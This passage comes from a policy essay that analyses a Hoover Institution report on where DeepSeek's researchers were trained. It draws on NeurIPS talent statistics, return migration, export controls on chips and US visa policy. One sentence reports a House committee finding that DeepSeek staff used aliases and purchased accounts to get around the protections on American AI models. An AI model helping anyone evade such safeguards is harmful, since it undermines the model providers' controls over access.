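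The selection effect is a problem here too, because people who spent five years in America and then settled there are mostly missing from the sample. A link between long stays and settling would therefore be hard to see even in a much larger group of DeepSeek authors. An American doctorate usually takes about five years or more, and 83 percent of the Chinese graduates in the official statistics were still in the country several years later. The similar rates at five and ten years also suggest that few people leave once they have stayed for five, although the two figures describe different graduating classes. These statistics don't directly measure the effect of a longer stay, but they don't support the idea that people who stay longer usually go home.

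### How many never leave China

Zegart and Johnston's argument that Chinese researchers have less need of the United States is better supported. The best evidence is a series of counts of NeurIPS authors. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* repeated the Paulson Institute's 2019 count for the 2022 conference, and two counts cover the 2025 conference. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's larger count, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 through the career histories that researchers enter on the conference's submission platform, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

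| NeurIPS year and count | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the US | China-educated authors working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Global AI Talent Tracker | 29% | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| 2022, Global AI Talent Tracker | 47% | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025, The Economist | 51% | 37% | 32% | 68% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 41% | 34% | 69% |

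(The 2022 and 2025 Carnegie figures in the last column come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026).)

The two counts for 2022 give different figures for the American share, so it has fallen by either eight or twelve percentage points since then, depending on the baseline. China is ahead in both 2025 counts.

The share of authors working in China grew because Chinese universities educated a larger share of them and because a larger share of those graduates now work in China. Of all authors, 57 percent took their first degrees in China, and 69 percent of that group work there, which comes to about 39 percent of all authors. At the 2019 rate of 37 percent, the graduates working in China would make up only about 21 percent. In total, 41 percent of authors work in China, so very few of those working there took their first degrees elsewhere.

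That fits The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), which reports that a new visa for scientists and generous research grants have had limited success. China has overtaken the United States on this measure almost entirely with people it educated itself. The United States still draws researchers from around the world, and Stan reports that it keeps 89 percent of its own.

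Whether authors who work in China returned from abroad or never left matters for the 2025 report's argument. The Economist found that about three-fifths of Chinese graduates in its sample continued their studies in China. Even if all the others took graduate degrees abroad and 28 percent of them returned, returnees would make up only 11 of every 100 China-educated authors, while 68 of the 100 work in China. The United States therefore never had the chance to retain most of China's top researchers. DeepSeek fits this pattern, since none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China, according to The Economist. That is consistent with the public biographies if Hong Kong counts as part of China.

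The American figures have changed just as much. In 2019, 56 percent of authors with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions. The Economist's figures imply about 22 percent in 2025, since roughly 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree and those institutions had 32 percent of all authors. The share fell, but the number of such people may well have risen, because the conference has grown a great deal.

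American institutions also depend more on Chinese graduates than they did in 2019, when 27 percent of their NeurIPS authors had first degrees from Chinese universities. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the share at 38 percent for 2022. The Economist's figure of 35 percent suggests a small drop since then, but the Carnegie Endowment's count shows a rise of four points.

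The share could have fallen even if America had not become less attractive, because Chinese universities have expanded and many of the new authors might never have applied to an American graduate school anyway. Data on researchers' movement are more direct evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes a Stanford report that the flow of AI experts into the United States is "dramatically slowing", and gives a drop of 89 percent since 2017, although more researchers were still arriving than leaving. So America has probably become less attractive to researchers, while China's own supply has also grown.

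NeurIPS is also an imperfect measure of who is ahead. As The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, and many of the best American researchers work in secretive companies that publish little. The counts therefore probably understate the American share, and this undercount may have grown since 2019. The results also depend on how selective the group is. In 2022 the United States was still "far and away the leading destination" for roughly the top 2 percent of researchers, according to MacroPolo, even as China gained ground in the wider group.

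### Who has gone back

News reports from 2026 describe more returns but give little idea of how many there are. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are moving back to China. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) covers the first half of the year and includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of a plant-identification app. Ten is a small number for several fields and two countries. Such lists also have the same weakness as the DeepSeek sample, because newspapers rarely report that a scientist has not moved.

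Early-career researchers who had returned to China from America, or moved between the two countries, told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies. Some still thought America had the better research environment. The Chinese government tries to influence these decisions, and its Qiming Plan offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. But the reasons the researchers gave fit ordinary career choices better than the "state-aligned" route in the 2025 report.

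American policy has given some people reasons to leave or not to come. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays, searches of electronic devices at the border, and a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. But discontented researchers don't always return to China. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* reports that Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly because its executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, but he then went to Google.

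## What the report means for export controls and how it was received

Zegart and Johnston think American policy relies too heavily on computing and on export controls, the rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. On the Hoover web page for the 2025 report, they call export controls and investment in computing "necessary but insufficient", but they don't say the controls have failed. In the white paper they write that these policies "alone cannot address" the challenge, and in the HAI brief they soften this to "cannot fully address".

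The report gives no evidence for the claim that export controls are necessary. It doesn't estimate how much the controls have slowed DeepSeek, which can't be measured from researchers' career records.

### What Zegart and Johnston recommend

Zegart and Johnston advise the United States to compete harder to attract and keep foreign researchers, and to improve the teaching of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in schools. They give no further detail in the white paper, such as a type of visa, a number of places or a budget. Better schools would take a long time to produce researchers, since a child who was ten in 2025 would probably finish a doctorate in about 2042.

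The brief that Stanford HAI published on May 6, 2025 addresses policymakers directly but is no more specific. In it, Zegart and Johnston write that attracting and permanently retaining the world's top talent "seems increasingly out of sync" with modern educational realities, yet in the next paragraph they urge the country to try harder to do it. They probably mean that the United States can no longer expect this to happen by itself.

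Zegart was a little more concrete in a podcast interview that the Hoover Institution (2025) recorded in July. She and the host, Elizabeth Economy, recommended fixing school mathematics, building national computing infrastructure for universities and strengthening partnerships with allies. Zegart also complained that federal spending on research and development, as a share of the economy, was a third of its 1960s peak. The recommendations include investment in computing, so she is clearly not proposing talent as an alternative to it.

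In the summary of its update, the Hoover Institution (2026) again names no specific measures, saying only that neither the retention problem nor the independence problem is likely to resolve itself without "concerted policy changes". The two problems need different policies. Easier visas might keep more of the researchers who train in America, but they can't improve retention among researchers who never came to the country.

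Johnston and Zegart broadened the argument in September 2026 with the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report*, which covers the whole American STEM workforce. They begin by complaining that governments measure talent much less systematically than chips or weapons. Hoover says the report assesses how well America develops, attracts and retains STEM talent, and warns that the country's advantages over China are narrowing rapidly. Hoover's description mentions no specific remedies.

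### How the press and Congress used the findings

The Washington Times (2025) covered the white paper two days after it came out, in a story about America losing its advantage in talent. It quoted the policy advice accurately and contrasted the findings with accusations that DeepSeek had stolen American technology. These included a House committee's finding that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and dozens of purchased accounts to get around the protections on American models. According to the newspaper, the study appeared to contradict the claim that an inexperienced team had relied entirely on other people's work. But the career data are evidence only against the claim of inexperience, since a researcher with 1,500 citations can still copy a rival's model.

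The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* made DeepSeek's Key Team look stronger than the report did. It compared the team's average h-index of 13.5 with OpenAI's median of 6, although OpenAI's average in the report is 12.1. It also compared the team's average citation count with OpenAI's median, which put DeepSeek ahead even though OpenAI's average is almost three times the Key Team's.

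The South Korean outlet The Asia Business Daily correctly reported the "necessary but insufficient" position but gave the number of authors as 232 instead of 223. It also said that 197 of the researchers, or 89 percent, had been affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point. The Stanford HAI brief also gives 89 percent, as a share of the 201 authors with known affiliations. But 197 out of 201 is 98 percent, which is the figure now in the white paper and on Hoover's web page.

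The correction matters little for the argument. The lower figure probably came from dividing by the wrong total, the 222 authors counted in a chart in the white paper, since 197 out of 222 is 89 percent. Dividing by 222 counts people with no known affiliation as having no Chinese one. The Decoder used a third total, 211, which would give 93 percent.

In the July interview, Zegart went further than the corrected figure supports when she said that 98 percent of the researchers "had significant training in China", since one publication from a Chinese address would be enough to put someone in that group. She also told Economy that some of the researchers with American experience had been in medical or bioengineering programs. Economy linked this to Liang's strategy of hiring from different fields, and Zegart agreed that DeepSeek had copied the way American universities bring disciplines together.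 DeepSeek may well hire this way, but the hospitals and drug companies in the career records are poor evidence of it because they are at least partly the result of database errors.

Zegart presented the report's main finding at a three-day course attended by 24 congressional staff members in the summer of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Reshapes Global Power* (2025). This does not show that the report changed any policy.

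The technology outlet DIGITIMES also covered the 2026 update. In *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, Hsiao (2026) wrote that the United States could not close its talent gap with China through visa curbs or export controls alone. This mixes up two problems. Export controls limit China's computing power but don't directly change how many researchers either country has, and visa curbs would probably make an American shortage worse.

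### Whether talent can make up for a shortage of chips

People who think chips are still the tightest limit on Chinese AI can cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang. In the 2024 interview in which he called the V2 team local, he said that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. He had reason to play up the obstacles his company had overcome, but he was well placed to know what was holding it back.

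DeepSeek's success also depended on American hardware. According to the V3 paper's abstract, which Zegart and Johnston reprint, the model's full training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. A cluster of 2,000 such chips could do that in about 58 days. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 US export rules. The US government banned its sale to China in October 2023. V3 therefore shows what a skilled team could do with chips that the earlier rules allowed, but it is little evidence of what the same team could do without them.

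As Gregory C. Allen testified, the $6 million figure also excluded all of DeepSeek's computing before the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true cost closer to half a billion dollars. If that estimate is roughly right, the researchers had far more computing power for experiments than the $6 million figure suggests. Export controls also take time to work, because chips already in China keep running for years.

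The case for talent is that good researchers get more out of each chip. According to the V2 paper's abstract, V2 cost 42.5 percent less to train than DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model and performed significantly better. For training, that saving is equivalent to having about 74 percent more chips. V2 could also generate text up to 5.76 times as fast. These are large gains, even though the earlier model's more conventional design made it fairly easy to improve on.

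DeepSeek's methods may not help China catch up, because DeepSeek published them and American companies with many more chips can use them too. The American companies mostly keep their own methods secret, as Zegart points out in the Hoover Institution interview. Talented researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by reaching a given level of performance with fewer of them. The question that matters for export controls is whether they can also catch up with a rival that has equally good researchers and more chips.

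The career data cannot show how chip supply affects a laboratory's results, because they cover one company and contain nothing about its computing power. A useful test would compare laboratories with similar staff and different numbers of chips, or follow one laboratory as its supply changed. At most, the DeepSeek data show that a shortage of researchers is unlikely to be what holds Chinese companies back.

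That finding could even strengthen the case for controls, because a country with many skilled researchers gains more from another shipment of chips than a country with few people who know how to use them. Zegart says in the interview that AI knowledge can't be contained the way nuclear material can, because so much of it is in people's heads. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, so in this respect they are more like nuclear material. Although her argument is a good reason to doubt that secrecy will work, it doesn't justify selling China more chips.

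In December 2025, President Trump nevertheless said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. If Zegart and Johnston are right about the strength of China's talent pipeline, decisions like this one matter more.

### Whether to keep Chinese students out

The report's findings can also support nearly the opposite of the policy Zegart and Johnston recommend. If American laboratories help a competitor advance, and knowledge flows only one way, the obvious response is to stop training the competitor's researchers.

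The best argument for doing so is that research depends on skills that people learn by working beside experts and can't easily get from papers. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece by students in The Stanford Review, describes returnees bringing home "the tacit art of doing research". A few such people can matter a great deal, as Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, shows. The students themselves want America to keep these researchers. They blame the rules for F-1 student visas, under which Chinese doctoral students are expected to go home afterward.

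Excluding these students would mostly keep out people who would have stayed in the United States. At the 83 percent stay rate of recent Chinese doctoral graduates, keeping out 100 of them would deny China at most 17 American-trained researchers and deprive the United States of 83. This would be worthwhile only if each person who leaves matters about five times as much to China as each person who stays matters to America. That may be true of someone like Yang, but nobody can identify future founders when they apply for a visa.

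A ban on short visits would be easier to defend. Visiting students usually go home, so the United States would lose fewer long-term researchers, and most of DeepSeek's US-affiliated researchers seem to have stayed only briefly. But short-term visitors probably learn less than doctoral students, and the career records contain errors, so some of those visits may never have happened.

In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a March 2026 Quincy Institute paper, Denis Simon argues for staying open to Chinese talent. He thinks the right question is whether the United States gains more from the exchange than it loses, not whether American universities trained China's talent, and he concludes that it gains a lot. Chinese students staff American laboratories, teach undergraduates and mostly stay to work. In 2023 they were nearly a quarter of the participants in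 the program that lets foreign STEM graduates work in America after their degrees.

Simon's advice, which he calls "smart openness", is much more specific than Zegart and Johnston's. Education and basic research would be open by default, with tighter controls on defined areas such as advanced chip manufacturing and military uses of AI. Officials would screen projects for risk instead of excluding people by nationality, and the government would pay for the security staff universities need. He also wants predictable visas and a clearer path to permanent residence for STEM graduates.

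Simon's evidence against broad restrictions includes the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter Chinese economic espionage. MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges of espionage or theft of intellectual property. He also cites research finding that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 percent after 2018, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The program probably contributed, though China was also offering better jobs and more research money in those years.

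Simon's proposal is weak because it relies on a line between basic research and sensitive applications, which is hard to draw in AI. The techniques behind a general-purpose language model are published, basic research, and an army would use the same techniques to build a military system. Narrow safeguards would therefore leave most of the training relevant to researchers at a company like DeepSeek open to everyone. Simon could reply that China can already provide that training itself.

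The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed a more aggressive kind of openness, a "weaponized brain drain" that would draw away China's top AI researchers and direct them to nonsensitive work, according to The Washington Times. Each recruit would be a gain for the United States and a loss for China. But China can respond by making it harder for researchers to leave. The Decoder mentions reports that a few prominent DeepSeek employees have had to hand in their passports.

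### Whether restrictions slow China or speed its self-reliance

Simon also argues in the Quincy Institute brief that restrictions backfire. When Chinese researchers lose access to American training, he writes, China has more reason to build its own alternatives, and Americans see less of what it is doing. This is plausible, but his own history of Chinese universities suggests that the effect is limited. He dates their great expansion to the late 1990s, long before the recent restrictions, when the United States was welcoming growing numbers of Chinese students.

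The DeepSeek data can't show whether restrictions sped this up. The China-only share barely changed between the 2025 report and the 2026 update, and most of the researchers had chosen their universities years earlier. The records also don't show why researchers stayed in China.

Restricting access to something works best when the other country can't replace it. The careers of DeepSeek's researchers suggest that China can already replace most of what American universities would teach its students. But Simon lists leading-edge semiconductors among the areas where China still faces bottlenecks. A ban on chips may push Chinese companies to develop their own, but in the meantime it takes away something they can't easily get elsewhere. The evidence therefore favors restricting chips over restricting students.

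American visa policy has been inconsistent. According to NRI Pulse, the White House introduced a charge of $100,000 in September 2025 for each new H-1B visa, the kind that companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. It argued that some companies were replacing Americans with cheaper foreign labor. According to Simon, people born in China received about 12 percent of H-1B approvals in fiscal year 2023, mostly for computer-related jobs.

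*White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reports that the White House's August 2026 science and technology strategy promises to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. The previous year's National Security Strategy had instead said that global talent "undercuts American workers". The new goal is close to what Zegart and Johnston recommend, at least for those fields, but not all the rules have changed to match it. In October, the economist Paola Sapienza warned in the Hoover Institution's *America Is Closing the Door to Talent* (2026) that the government was still rewriting the rules for recruiting scientists and engineers, with little public attention.
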